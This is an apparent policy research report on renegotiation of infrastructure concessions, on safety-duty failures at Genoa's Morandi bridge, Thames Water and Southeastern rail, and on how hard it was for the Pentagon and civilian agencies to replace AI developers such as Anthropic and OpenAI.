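Of the 94 government-led renegotiations, 93 were in Mexico and Brazil. They peaked in Mexico in 1995 and in Brazil in 1999, in each case the year after a presidential election and just after a currency crisis. The model is meant to separate the two causes, but two episodes provide little evidence for doing so. Argentina and Chile also held elections, but their governments led none of the renegotiations in the sample.

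Economic shocks also pushed firms to reopen contracts. Most of the 53 firm-led renegotiations were in Argentina and Colombia, and they clustered around recessions. This is some evidence against the view that firms reopen contracts mainly because they planned to from the start.

In this sample, governments were less likely to reopen contracts that relied on private investment, while firms were more likely to ask for changes to them. These results are harder to reconcile with the obsolescing bargain, which implies that governments should be keenest to reopen such contracts.

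### Corruption changes who reopens the contract

Guasch and Straub (2012), in *Corruption and Concession Renegotiations*, analysed more than 300 of these Latin American contracts and found that in more corrupt countries, firms led more renegotiations and governments led significantly fewer.

The first half of this result is easy to understand, since a firm with friends in the ministry can expect officials to favor its requests. For the second half, Guasch and colleagues suggest that officials and operators may already be sharing the profits of an overgenerous contract, so the officials have no reason to reopen it. They also mention that corrupt renegotiations may stay hidden.

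Either way, a government that never challenges its supplier may not be getting a good deal. But the corruption measure covers whole countries, so the result can't show which contracts involved bribes.

### When governments use renegotiation to spend more

Chile had one of the lowest rates in Guasch's data, with 10 renegotiations in 123 concessions by 2000. But Engel, Fischer and Galetovic (2014) report in *Renegotiations* that by 2006, 47 of the 50 concessions that Chile's public works ministry had awarded since 1992 had been renegotiated. The two figures are compatible because two thirds of Guasch's Chilean concessions were in energy and many of the others were still new. An early count can therefore greatly understate how often a programme's concessions will be renegotiated.

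In Chile, the government usually did the asking. Guasch, Benitez and colleagues (2014), in *Contract Renegotiation of Transport PPP Projects*, present figures for public-private partnerships (PPPs), a broader term that includes concessions:

| | Chile | Colombia | Peru |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renegotiations | 60 | 403 | 44 |
| Government-led | 84% | 40% | 64% |
| Firm-led | 12% | 20% | 23% |
| Joint | 4% | 40% | 13% |
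| Purpose: additional works only | 69% | 39% | 17% |
| Purpose: changed conditions only | 22% | 55% | 83% |

Governments can use additional works to get around the budget. Suppose a minister wants a new motorway junction before the next election. Paying for it directly would require money from this year's budget and parliament's approval. Instead, the minister can ask the motorway's operator to build the junction and, in return, let it collect tolls for another three years. The minister gets the junction now, but future drivers pay for it and a future government gets the road back three years later.

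*Soft Budgets and Renegotiations in Public-Private Partnerships* (Engel, Fischer and Galetovic, 2009) presents a model in which firms bid low because they expect the government to make up the difference later, and the government uses the same renegotiation to add spending that its successors must pay for. The Chilean data were consistent with these predictions. The model also implies that governments would lose this incentive to spend if they had to count PPP investment as current spending.

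Renegotiations can involve large sums. Engel, Fischer and Galetovic (2019) examine more than 500 renegotiations in Chile, Colombia and Peru. They calculate that the amount renegotiated each year averaged 9.5% of the initial investment in Colombia and 3.6% in Peru. At Colombia's rate, the renegotiated total would exceed the initial investment in under 11 years. According to *Soft budgets and renegotiations in public-private partnerships*, a version of the same research, the total had already exceeded the initial investment in 11 of 25 Colombian concessions.

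In all three countries, more than 45% of renegotiation by value happened during construction. The paper treats this as evidence against the idea that renegotiation mostly deals with gaps in contracts, presumably because surprises should accumulate over the decades that follow. But construction is also when engineers find bad soil and residents learn that the road divides their village, so early renegotiation is about equally consistent with budget manipulation, low bids and poor planning.

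It seems clearer that neither side needs to be exploiting the other. The minister gets a junction, the operator gets more tolls, and the people who pay have no part in the negotiation. More competition between suppliers wouldn't prevent such a deal, just as it wouldn't stop an official and a supplier from dropping a safety duty they both want gone.

### Rates outside the Latin American sample

Later counts in Latin America are higher. Guasch and colleagues give a rate of 68% across all sectors, including 78% in transport and 41% in electricity, with renegotiation coming after one year on average. These figures come from slides marked as work in progress, which put the rate for water at 87% in one place and 92% in another. Some of the increase may come from a broader definition than in Guasch's book, since the slides count any change in how the two sides share risks.

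Renegotiation is common in richer countries too, so weak courts and inexperienced regulators can't be the whole explanation. The same slides list other researchers' estimates of 40% for US highways, 50% for French motorways, 73% for French car parks and 55% for British partnerships in all sectors. Risso, in the *European Journal of Government and Economics*, cites Portuguese rates of 67% in water and 100% in transport.

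The broadest count, a study by the Global Infrastructure Hub, found a lower rate of about one in three (48 renegotiations in 146 projects), according to a World Bank guide to public-private partnerships. The rate was 58% in Latin America and 42% in transport.

These figures don't support a single worldwide rate because the studies cover different sectors, follow contracts for different lengths of time and differ in what they count. Roughly a third to three quarters of long-term transport and water contracts seem to get reopened, often within a few years. The figure for a particular country could easily fall outside that range.

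### The case for reopening contracts

Some of this renegotiation was good for the public. Argentina's contracts before 2002 set many utility rates in dollars, when one peso was worth one dollar. Within months of the devaluation, a dollar cost more than three pesos. If the companies had applied the contracts, a household with a 30-peso bill would have owed more than 90 pesos, while its wages were still in pesos.

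According to Guasch and colleagues, the government converted the rates to pesos and then refused any significant increase, and dozens of firms took it to international arbitration. The firms had a strong legal case because their contracts provided for this risk. But it's hard to believe that tripling everyone's water bill during an economic collapse would have served the public better. Splitting the loss might have been fairer. By 2005, most of the pre-crisis concessions were still being renegotiated.

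In Cochabamba, Bolivia, a water concession began in October 1999 with steep tariff increases to pay for an expensive supply scheme. Violent protests followed, and the government ended the contract the next April. Guasch blames the contract's design, including the failure to phase in the increases. An early agreement to spread them out would have counted as a renegotiation, and it might have saved the concession.

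Renegotiation can also benefit the public without hurting the operator. In Guasch and colleagues' model of government-led renegotiation, a newly elected government can ask a high-cost operator to supply more water, paying it just enough to cover the extra cost. In Peru, 47% of renegotiations carried no cost by one measure in the 2014 slides, and 77% carried no direct cost by another, so many may have been minor adjustments.

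The International Transport Forum's *Public Private Partnerships for Transport Infrastructure* accepts that renegotiation is useful after events that neither side could foresee or control. But it warns that the parties may also use it to change the original balance of costs and benefits, and concludes that renegotiation should be rare if the contract is set up well. That seems about right for a road, but it may be too strict for a product that changes every few months, because a contract that was never reopened would probably be out of date.

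### How much of it was opportunistic?

None of these studies shows how many renegotiations were opportunistic. They record who asked and what changed, but not whether the other side would have agreed if it could have left without losing anything. Guasch argues that renegotiations were too frequent and came too early for honest surprises to explain them, and cases like Azurix support him. However, the clusters around recessions are evidence for honest surprises. It is reasonable to believe that opportunism was common, but any specific percentage would be a guess.

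The terms that operators won are also a poor measure of what the public lost, because it's unclear what would have happened without renegotiation. When an operator wins a tariff increase, the alternative might have been the original tariff for another twenty years, or a bankrupt operator and a rescue at public expense. Guasch and colleagues put the cost of the Mexican government's 1997 bailout of 52 private highways at $7 billion to $12 billion.

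The most useful findings for AI partnerships are probably those that don't depend on physical infrastructure. Contracts lasted longer where the government had other suppliers and where a regulator already existed, and both sides found ways to pass costs to people who weren't part of the negotiations. The percentages are much less likely to apply to AI, because a developer doesn't have to put most of its investment into fixed assets in one customer's territory.

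The data are thinnest on service standards and reporting requirements, the terms that matter most for AI. Guasch's definition of renegotiation includes changes to service standards, but his list of outcomes covers only money, investment and contract length, so it doesn't show how often operators won looser standards or no longer had to report on their operations.

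## What happened to safety and disclosure duties when an operator could not easily be replaced?

Most of the evidence on safety and disclosure duties comes from individual cases, including two well-documented ones in Italy and Britain. Genoa's Morandi bridge, part of an Italian motorway concession, collapsed in 2018 and killed 43 people. The operator had not carried out the required monitoring, although nobody had formally relaxed the duty. During the attempt to rescue Thames Water, Britain's largest water company, the company's creditors openly asked for looser duties in return for new money.

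### The Genoa bridge

The bridge opened in 1967 on a main route between northern Italy and the French Riviera. Its stay cables were encased in concrete, which made the steel inside hard to inspect. On 14 August 2018, a 200-metre section collapsed during a rainstorm.

In 2018, Autostrade per l'Italia, which the state had owned until 1999, ran the motorway under a concession contract that dated from 2007 and was due to expire in 2038. Autostrade's own engineering subsidiary, SPEA, monitored the bridge, so the inspectors belonged to the group that would have to pay for any repairs they recommended. The transport ministry was supposed to check that SPEA monitored the bridge properly.

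In early 2018 the ministry published part of the contract but withheld the financial annexes, which the ministry and the company released only after the collapse. Publishing the annexes earlier might have started an argument about tolls, but people would have needed the inspection results to learn that a cable was failing.

If the state had ended the concession early, even for a serious breach of contract, it would have owed the operator the present value of its lost profits up to 2038, less a 10% penalty. Estimates of this payment ran to more than €20 billion.

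In December 2019 the government issued a decree that replaced this formula with one based mainly on works the company had not yet written off. That cut the likely bill to around €7 billion. Autostrade's parent company, Atlantia, correctly objected that the state was using legislation to rewrite a signed contract.

The two sides settled in July 2020 without ending the concession. Autostrade agreed to pay €3.4 billion in compensation, and Atlantia agreed to give up control of the company. The state removed the owners by helping to buy them out, and in May 2022 the state lender Cassa Depositi e Prestiti and two investment firms, Blackstone and Macquarie, completed the purchase of Atlantia's stake for about €8 billion.

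After a four-year criminal trial, a court in Genoa convicted 32 of the 57 defendants on 16 July 2026, as Barry and Hendrie report in *The ex-CEO of Italian highway operator and 31 others convicted* (2026). Giovanni Castellucci, Autostrade's former chief executive, received the longest sentence, 12 years. He was already serving six years over a 2013 coach crash that killed 40 people on another Italian motorway, according to Xinhua's *Former Italian highway company CEO sentenced to 12 years* (2026). His lawyers said they would appeal the Genoa verdict, and the court has until January 2027 to publish its full reasons.

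Autostrade and SPEA themselves had left the trial earlier by paying roughly €30 million, which spared them a possible ban from public contracts. By then they had compensated victims and adopted new safety procedures, which is a respectable reason for leniency. But the state also relied on Autostrade for about half of its toll motorways, so a ban would have been awkward, and it's hard to know how realistic the threat was.

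In its summary, the court called the collapse "foreseeable and preventable". It relied in part on a 1967 ministry circular in finding that some defendants at Autostrade and SPEA had failed to carry out required monitoring. It also found that some ministry officials had failed to oversee that monitoring. The defendants blamed a construction defect. Castellucci's lawyers said he had relied on Italy's leading engineers and suggested he was a scapegoat.

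According to the court's summary, people whose job was to check the bridge didn't check it properly. It would be a stretch to blame that neglect on dependence on Autostrade, because officials would have to have known about the danger and held back for fear of losing the operator. Raffaele Caruso, a lawyer who welcomed the verdict, said the problem had been known since 1993, when maintenance began on the bridge's other two pylons. The state still owned Autostrade in 1993, so a private operator's bargaining power can't explain the first six years of inaction.

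The cost of ending the concession may still have mattered before the collapse, because an operator that would collect billions even after a serious breach has less reason to fear the ministry. The effect of that cost is much clearer after the collapse, because the government spent almost two years threatening to end the concession and never did.

### Thames Water and its creditors

Thames Water supplies water and treats sewage for about 16 million people in and around London. It holds a licence instead of a concession, and the regulator, Ofwat, sets its prices and performance targets every five years. Under a scheme called outcome delivery incentives, water companies pay penalties for missing targets and can earn rewards for beating them. The current period runs from 2025 to 2030, so relaxing the scheme for one company before the period ends would be much like renegotiating a contract.

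Thames Water has more than £20 billion of debt. In 2024 its shareholders cancelled their planned investment and gave up on the company, and Ofwat placed it under closer monitoring. Since then, its creditors have been the only ones with a large financial reason to rescue it. The senior creditors formed a consortium called London & Valley Water (L&VW).

Penalties were a problem for the rescue of Thames Water from the start. In *Reject Thames Water investors and ensure new regulation prevents repeat* (2026), the EFRA Committee, made up of MPs who scrutinise environmental policy, expects the company to accrue more than £900 million in penalties over five years. The committee describes a "doom loop", in which fines leave a failing company with less money to fix the failures that caused them.

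Ofwat's first concession was fairly small, since it let Thames delay paying most of two penalties but did not reduce them. In August 2025 it agreed to a payment plan under which Thames would pay 20%, or £24.5 million, by the end of September. Thames could pay the other 80%, roughly £98 million, after a restructuring or a period of special administration, and by March 2030 at the latest. Ofwat said the plan still held the company to account while recognising its efforts to raise money.

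The creditors wanted much more than that. Thames Water's *Recapitalisation Update on L&VW's Proposal* (2026) describes their March 2026 offer, which would have paid all outstanding fines but replaced the company's outcome delivery incentives with "minimum expectations and performance targets" until 2030. The funding also depended on further talks with regulators about enforcement. Mitchell, in *London & Valley Water ups equity for Thames but pursues concessions*, notes that some terms were more favourable than those other water companies had received, and takes the enforcement condition to mean that the creditors would seek further concessions.

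Ofwat seems to have been open to some relief. City AM's *Thames Water could dodge fines under controversial new Ofwat deal*, citing the Financial Times, reports that the regulator was planning to accept "undertakings" in place of fines until 2030. An undertaking commits a company to spend money on fixing the problem that led to a breach. If a sewage works keeps overflowing, for example, spending £10 million on bigger tanks may help the river more than paying £10 million to the Treasury. But the company may have owed its customers those tanks anyway, in which case the undertaking replaces a fine with spending the company already had to make.

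The government was less willing to make concessions. On 16 June 2026 the environment secretary, Emma Reynolds, wrote to Ofwat objecting to "switching off parts of the penalty regime", to lower performance standards and to delays of up to a decade in some investments (Defra, *Environment Secretary of State's letter to Ofwat*, 2026). The delayed work included wastewater treatment linked to legal requirements and projects important to drinking water safety. Reynolds said the letter wasn't a direction, and the decision stayed with Ofwat.

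The creditors replied that their plan was the fastest way to improve results for customers and the environment and would cost taxpayers nothing, according to TerraDaily's *UK govt opposes private rescue bid for Thames Water*. They made a better offer on 1 December. The table compares it with the March offer, using figures from the company's announcement, Wraight's *Thames Water board recommends L&VW recapitalisation to Ofwat* (2026), and EconoTimes' *Lenders Propose £10 Billion Package to Avert Thames Water Nationalization* (2026).

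| Term | March 2026 offer | December 2026 offer |
|---|---|---|
| New equity | £3.35 billion | £3.5 billion |
| New debt | Up to £6.55 billion | Up to £6.55 billion |
| Write-off of senior (Class A) debt | 30% | 40%, or £6.4 billion |
| Total spending, 2025 to 2030 | £20.4 billion | £21.1 billion |
| Outstanding fines | Paid in full | Paid in full |
| Future penalties | No outcome delivery incentives until 2030 | £1.47 billion set aside for future fines |
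| Government's rights | No special share | A "golden share" with vetoes over major asset sales and foreign takeovers |

The larger write-off alone costs the senior creditors about £1.6 billion more than the March terms. The consortium says the golden share would also let the government enforce the new shareholders' promises (Reuters, *Thames Water's creditors offer $4.58 billion in equity in rescue bid*, 2026). So refusing the first offer seems to have secured better terms, at least on paper.

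It is less clear what happened to the penalties. The £1.47 billion could be money the creditors have set aside for fines under the usual scheme. Or it could be a fixed payment that replaces the scheme, since the March offer also paired its exemption with an up-front sum for redress. If Thames can keep whatever it doesn't pay in fines, each sewage spill it prevents still saves it money. If it hands over the whole sum regardless, another spill adds nothing to what it pays. The sum is well above the £900 million in penalties that MPs expect, but a larger payment in advance wouldn't restore the financial incentive to prevent spills.

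In early December Ofwat had yet to decide. The proposal is non-binding and still relies on changes to Ofwat's price and spending settlement for 2025 to 2030. Thames is also asking a court for a one-year delay to debt payments due in March 2027. If the court allows creditors to meet, they are due to vote on 17 December, with a final hearing on 13 January.

### Was the problem dependence, debt or weak supervision?

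London depends on its water network, but much less on the network's owners. Under special administration, a court appoints an administrator to run a failing water company with government funding. The water supply continues while the administrator restructures the company and looks for a buyer.

The obstacles to using special administration are mostly legal and financial. The law allows it when a company is insolvent or seriously breaches its duties, but the EFRA Committee says the rules on performance are so vague that acting on poor performance alone risks a court battle. The campaign group Good Law Project (2026) disputes this and told Ofwat in September that officials had misunderstood the law. In a Commons debate reproduced by Westminster Brief, the opposition's environment spokesperson said nationalisation could cost taxpayers up to £20 billion. Reynolds replied that special administration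 isn't nationalisation and that the state would try to recover its money when the company left the regime.

Ministers preferred to avoid special administration. In January 2026 one told MPs that the government wanted to support a "market-led solution" but would not hesitate to seek special administration if Thames became insolvent (Parallel Parliament, 2026). That preference gave the creditors some bargaining power. But their position was also weak, because MPs expected the company to run out of money around the end of the year, and the creditors could then have lost far more than they were offering to write off.

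Debt seems to explain Thames Water's case for special terms better than dependence does. Every water company in England has a local monopoly, so if being irreplaceable were enough, they should all be able to get the penalty scheme switched off. Thames's creditors asked for special terms because the company couldn't pay its debts, fines and repair bills at once. With half the debt, it would have had a much weaker case for relief.

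Supervision had already been weak earlier, when regulators let the debt build up. Reynolds called Thames's condition "a failure of regulation" and blamed previous governments for cutting enforcement budgets and letting water companies monitor themselves. An independent review recommended abolishing Ofwat, and the government quickly agreed, according to a summary by the law firm Slaughter and May. Ministers had an interest in blaming their predecessors, but the EFRA Committee also concluded that Ofwat's turnaround regime starts too late.

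Thames gives a different account. Thames Water (2025) argued that Ofwat's settlement, which allowed £4 billion less than the company had asked for, didn't adequately support the investment it needed. The company and Ofwat agreed several times to postpone its formal appeal while the rescue talks continued. In the annual results for the year to March 2026, chief executive Chris Weston said the company was now "a very different business" from two years earlier and was performing better. Both accounts could be partly right, since a network can need more money than the regulator allows and also have owners who borrowed too much.

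The creditors asked for both more money and looser duties. The bargaining therefore only partly resembles the case of a dependent agency with a fixed price, in which the supplier seeks a waiver because it can't get more money. Under both offers, customers' bills would stay close to the path Ofwat had set until 2030, but the creditors also wanted a higher permitted return on investment, and Reynolds expected the March proposal to raise bills.

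Disclosure has also been poor. Beyond the Vote's *Reforming the water sector* (2025), summarising a July 2025 hearing, reports that Thames gave the EFRA Committee misleading information and then withheld board minutes about the bidding for the company. The committee also complained that the public knew little about the more than 100 firms in the consortium. The rules require background checks on a water company's shareholders but not on its creditors, even when the creditors are about to become its owners. This gap exists because Parliament wrote the rules for a different kind of owner, and it has little to do with debt or dependence.

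### A rail operator that the government did replace

Britain's railways are a counter-example, because the government could replace the operator quickly. In September 2021 the UK transport department found that Southeastern, which ran trains between London, Kent and parts of Sussex, had failed to declare more than £25 million of public money that it should have returned, some of it dating back to 2014. A state-owned company took over the trains on 17 October, less than three weeks after the department announced its decision. The government later fined the operator £23.5 million. Go-Ahead, Southeastern's majority owner, repaid the undeclared money, apologised and admitted serious errors.

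Like a water company's customers, Southeastern's commuters in Kent had no rival to switch to, but the operator owned very little of what the service needed. The state owned the track, leasing companies owned the trains, and the staff could transfer to a new operator. The law required the government to keep services going if a franchise ended, so it had a public company ready to take over. The existing contract was also about to expire, and the department could decline to renew it without owing a termination payment like the one in Autostrade's contract.

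The case was only a partial success. The department took years to notice the missing money, and a sum in a set of accounts is easier to verify than the condition of a steel cable inside concrete. The takeover is therefore better evidence that a state can punish a known breach than that it will find one. An overseer who inspects a bridge or tests an AI model has to find the breach first, and that is harder than punishing it.

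The government made a weaker version of the same preparation at Thames, hiring FTI Consulting in 2025 to plan for special administration, more than a year before the creditors made their December offer. This plausibly made the threat of special administration more believable, although the company's shortage of cash probably did more.

### What can be generalised from three cases

These cases don't show how often safety duties fail. Genoa and Thames are well documented because they went badly, in Genoa's case through a four-year trial. Southeastern was also selected, because the government acted. A fair sample would include the many concessions where the operator did its inspections and filed its reports, and nobody had a reason to write about it.

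The Genoa case shows that a safety duty can stop working without any renegotiation. The wording of the duty never changed, so a study that counted contract amendments would have missed the failure. The same could happen in an AI partnership, where an agreement might require safety tests for years after anyone has stopped doing them carefully. Comparing the first version of the contract with the latest would catch a waiver like the one Thames's creditors wanted, but it wouldn't catch neglect.

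The three cases also suggest that "hard to replace" covers two problems. Nobody could replace the motorway, the water pipes or the railway at reasonable cost, but replacing the company in charge was cheap at Southeastern, uncertain at Thames and very expensive at Autostrade. The government acted most decisively where replacing the company was cheapest. With only three cases, other explanations are possible. Southeastern was also the smallest of the three disputes, and settling it did not require billions of pounds.

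That distinction may not apply well to AI. The government could put new managers in charge of Kent's trains within weeks because it controlled the track and could keep using the trains. A government usually doesn't own the AI model it relies on, so removing the developer could mean losing the model too. But an agency can buy a different model from a competitor.

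## How hard is it for a government to replace a developer's models?

On 27 February 2026, after a dispute with Anthropic over its limits on military use, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the Pentagon six months to stop using the company's model, Claude. The Pentagon had signed agreements with four frontier developers in 2025, but Claude was the only frontier model running on its classified networks.

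By the department's own account, it had only just noticed how much it depended on Claude. After US forces captured Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro, in January, Anthropic asked Palantir, the defence software company that hosted Claude on secure networks, whether the military had used the model in the raid, according to *Top Pentagon official recalls the ‘whoa moment’* (Ma, 2026). Anthropic called the question routine. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, worried that a safeguard might shut the software down during the next operation. He raised this with Hegseth, and remembers it as a "whoa moment" for the department's leaders. In September he told reporters it had been a mistake to be "solely reliant on one model", whichever company made it, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026).

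Michael had a reason to stress the danger, because it supported his case against Anthropic's restrictions. But the admission also embarrassed his own department, and another official had already conceded the point. Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) reports that official as saying it would be difficult to replace Claude quickly because rivals "are just behind" in specialised government applications. So the classified networks did depend on Claude in early 2026.

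The Pentagon had agreements with three other developers, and no contract made Anthropic its exclusive supplier, but it still ended up with one model for its most important uses, for fairly mundane reasons. A defence official told Defense One that Claude was the easiest model to deploy on Amazon's cloud, which supplies the largest share of the military's cloud computing (*It would take the Pentagon months to replace Anthropic's AI tools*, 2026). Michael added that Anthropic's competitors had done less to place their own engineers with customers.

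### Seven months to remove Claude

Before the order, people familiar with the dispute gave Defense One widely varying forecasts. They said the military might go three months or longer without an equally powerful tool on its classified networks, and that fully replacing Claude could take a year or more.

Hegseth's six months would have ended on 27 August. Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026) reports that two Pentagon memos delayed the deadline. The Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, signed the first on 6 March, allowing 180 days, which moved the deadline to 2 September. On 2 April she signed an almost identical memo that restarted the 180 days and moved the deadline to 29 September. Seven weeks later, the Air Force issued its own order of less than a page.

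On 10 September, Michael estimated that "about 90%" had moved to other models and said the rest would follow by the end of the month. The Pentagon missed its first target by at least two weeks, and by about a month if it finished at the end of September. Michael gave no breakdown of the 90%, and the remaining 10% may well have been the hardest to move. Davies could also grant exemptions for critical work where "no viable alternative exists", according to CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*, so a system could in principle keep Claude past the deadline.

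A one-month delay is small for a large government IT project. The whole removal took about seven months, which was closer to the optimistic forecasts than the pessimistic ones.

It's harder to say when Claude left the Maven Smart System, the Palantir software that the military uses for intelligence analysis and targeting. On 19 March, Air Force Times (2026) carried a Reuters report that Palantir would have to replace Claude in Maven and rebuild parts of the software. The next day, a Marine Corps colonel said the Corps would not use Claude in Maven at all (Rozouvan and Barton, *US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs*). *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (Tech Times, 2026) reported that the Pentagon was still testing replacements across its classified systems in early June. Michael said in September that all the Maven work had moved "months ago". In October, Palantir's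 technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said only that Claude had "already been replaced", with no operational impact (Stan, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*, 2026).

These accounts could all be true. One service can stop using a model while Palantir is still rebuilding the software for the others, and "months ago" might mean June or July. But if Michael meant the spring, his account is hard to reconcile with the testing in June. He and Sankar both benefit if the change looks easy, because Michael led it and Palantir sells software that lets customers switch models. In the same interview, Sankar credited that ability with driving the company's commercial growth.

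### Why the model was the easy part

Installing a different model on a classified network takes minutes, according to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*. Most of the seven months was spent on what people had built around Claude.

| What the Pentagon had to replace | What this involved | Reported time or cost |
|---|---|---|
| The model | Installing another one | Minutes |
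| Security approval | Recertifying each system for military use | Months, or 12 to 18 months by one estimate |
| Prompts, agents and automated workflows | Rebuilding them for a new model | Some staff went back to Excel in the meantime |
| Staff knowledge | Learning where the new model makes mistakes | Months of trial and error with Claude, now less useful |
| Contractors' software | Finding every product that relies on Claude | A complex inventory before any removal could start |

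The estimate of 12 to 18 months came from Joe Saunders, who runs the government contractor RunSafe Security, but the Pentagon moved faster. Saunders may have been too pessimistic, or officials may have approved the new models more quickly than they normally would. Rushed approval would have a hidden drawback, because recertification is how the military checks that a system is safe to use.

Staff knowledge is the least obvious item in the table, and what staff learn about one model may not apply to the next. Suppose an analyst has learned that a model often gets dates wrong in translated reports, so she checks every date. Her new model gets the dates right but sometimes confuses two villages with similar names. She keeps checking dates and doesn't notice when the villages are mixed up. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official who studies how people over-rely on machines, told Scientific American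 that she worried about this early in the change.

Contractors might use Claude without knowing it, because software companies build on one another's products. The Air Force Research Laboratory gave its contractors until 1 August to find and report every use of Claude, and until 1 September to remove it.

Some of the delay was deliberate. Air Force Times describes staff who were "slow-rolling" the change because they were still using Claude to create automated workflows, and one federal agency's chief information officer who planned to wait in the hope of a settlement. Waiting made some sense while a judge might still reverse the ban, which an appeals court upheld on 25 September, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The technical work therefore probably needed less than seven months, but that figure leaves out the work that staff did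 more slowly or dropped. None of these accounts gives the cost of the change in dollars.

Users' opinions of the models also conflict. In March, one contractor called Claude the best model and complained that xAI's Grok gave inconsistent answers to the same question. By September, Michael said that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" and found Grok much faster. These products can change a lot in six months, so users may have changed their minds because the models had improved.

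Another official told Vincent that 20 minutes with a personal Claude subscription at home could match four hours of work on government systems. The official blamed the setup of the Pentagon's own platform, GenAI.mil, where staff couldn't build agents or connect the platform to their email. A better model would not have fixed either problem, so the difference doesn't show how much the Pentagon lost by giving up Claude.

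The National Security Agency, which is part of the Defense Department, is the clearest exception to the pattern of easy replacement. In April, two sources told Axios that the agency was using Anthropic's newest and most powerful model, Mythos Preview, despite the ban (*Scoop*, 2026). Axios attributed this to the government's cybersecurity needs. The model was too new for the agency to have built years of habits around it, so the agency presumably wanted it because no rival was as good.

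Spreading work across several suppliers protects a government if one of them leaves, but it doesn't help much if one supplier is far ahead at something the government badly needs. Such a lead may last only a few months, but a government that needs the capability during that time is still in a weak bargaining position.

### Dependence on the software around the model

The project behind Maven changed suppliers before Claude was added to the system. Google, an early partner, withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested. According to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, Palantir stepped in and has been the main industry partner since.

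Maven has since spread to every US combatant command, the headquarters that run military operations in each region of the world. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026) reported that the Pentagon decided in March 2026 to make Maven a "program of record", which gives it stable funding. The department's AI chief said in September that Maven had replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems, and commands were starting to use it for logistics and budgeting, according to Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026).

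As the Pentagon was removing Claude, it was becoming more dependent on the software Claude had run in. Sankar said that people who build applications on Maven can now choose between models from xAI, OpenAI and Google, as well as open-weight models such as Nvidia's Nemotron. Having this choice makes each developer easier to replace. It also increases the Pentagon's dependence on Palantir, because Palantir's product contains the connections to the data, the users' workflows and the choice of models.

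Replacing Palantir would mean reconnecting all of that, and the military has already given up several of the systems it might have gone back to. Palantir's Maven-related contracts with US security agencies could be worth more than $1 billion. This doesn't show that Palantir has used its position to demand better terms. But anyone looking for hold-up in military AI should probably watch Palantir, which owns the platform, at least as closely as the developers whose models run on it.

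Easy replacement can also weaken safety conditions, because a user who can switch models from a menu may leave a developer that forbids some use for one that allows it. Being hard to replace doesn't guarantee that a developer can hold to its conditions, either. In early 2026, Anthropic had the only frontier model on the classified networks and a war with Iran was under way, which put it in about as strong a position as a supplier can have. The Pentagon still chose to switch despite the difficulty.

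### From $1 to paying by use

Civilian agencies faced a milder form of the same question. In August 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google offered their models to the federal government at almost no cost through OneGov, the General Services Administration's programme for government-wide software deals. Those prices began to expire in autumn 2026.

| Developer | Introductory price | When it ends or ended | New price |
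|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $1 per agency | 30 September 2026 | 50% off usage until 31 December 2028 |
| Anthropic | $1 per user | End of October 2026, after a one-month extension | 40% off usage |
| Google | $0.47 per agency | 28 February 2027, after two extensions | Not announced |

Under the new deals, agencies pay for tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. OpenAI charges no access fee and has waived its monthly licence fee of $15 per user, as Will (2026) reports in *OpenAI, GSA strike OneGov deal for ChatGPT through 2028*. An agency that stops using ChatGPT therefore stops paying.

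Agencies now pay based on how much they use. If an agency has 10,000 staff who each use $20 of tokens a month at list price, its usage comes to $2.4 million a year. The agency would pay $1.2 million with OpenAI's discount or $1.44 million with Anthropic's, compared with $1 under OpenAI's introductory deal.

Budgeting also gets harder. Wilkinson cites the research firm Gartner, which warns that buyers struggle to predict these bills because vendors reveal little about how they count tokens. An analyst at Forrester, another research firm, adds that a small group of heavy users can account for much of the cost. A team that has an agent search an archive overnight might use more tokens than hundreds of colleagues who each ask a few questions a day. OpenAI, by contrast, promotes its deal as offering "cost predictability".

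GSA says OneGov has saved almost $1.7 billion, including $1.4 billion on AI tools for about 3.5 million federal employees. That is about $400 per employee. If GSA measured the saving against list prices, it probably overstated it, since few agencies would have bought AI tools for everyone at full price.

### Were the $1 offers low bids?

The $1 offers from OpenAI and Anthropic were almost certainly below cost, like a low bid for a concession, and the developers later got better terms. About a year later, both charge agencies for what they use.

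The rest of the comparison is weaker. Oakland's cable operator won a 15-year franchise, which shut out its rivals, and then changed what it had promised. The AI developers made similar offers within weeks of each other, and agencies could accept all of them. The offers also had an end date from the start. OpenAI and Anthropic did not raise the price until that date, so buyers could foresee the increase. An agency that planned around a $1 price made a forecasting error, but the developers did not break a promise to it.

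"Introductory offer" is therefore a better description than "low bid". Introductory offers can still create dependence, and are often meant to. More than a million government employees already had access to ChatGPT when OpenAI announced its new deal, which extends eligibility to about 23 million people across federal, state, local and tribal government. Wilkinson describes agencies as contending with "dependency on promotional pricing". An agency's dependence varies with how its staff used the tools. Someone who used ChatGPT to tidy up emails can switch to Gemini within an hour, while a benefits office that built its case-sorting around one model's output would face a smaller version of the Pentagon's problem.

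Near-zero prices may also have led smaller suppliers to give up on the federal market, leaving agencies with fewer alternatives when the free year ended. A large developer can afford to give its product away to the federal government for a year, but a smaller company might not be able to.

Agencies also got little notice of the renewal terms. OpenAI's new deal came 20 days before the old one ran out, and Anthropic's came four days before. Google's offer expired on Sunday, 15 November, and its extension appeared on a GSA web page the following Tuesday (Will, 2026, *Google again extends GSA OneGov deal for Gemini*). An agency that needed months to move its work elsewhere would have had to decide whether to leave before it knew the new price.

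### What agencies got besides a discount

The protections in these deals are mostly commercial. Agencies are free to leave, and they can buy OpenAI's models directly, from resellers or through several cloud marketplaces, so a change of cloud provider is less likely to force a change of model. Some of the models run in environments that have passed FedRAMP, the federal security review for cloud services. OpenAI's deal also includes training, and GSA says the deal safeguards government data.

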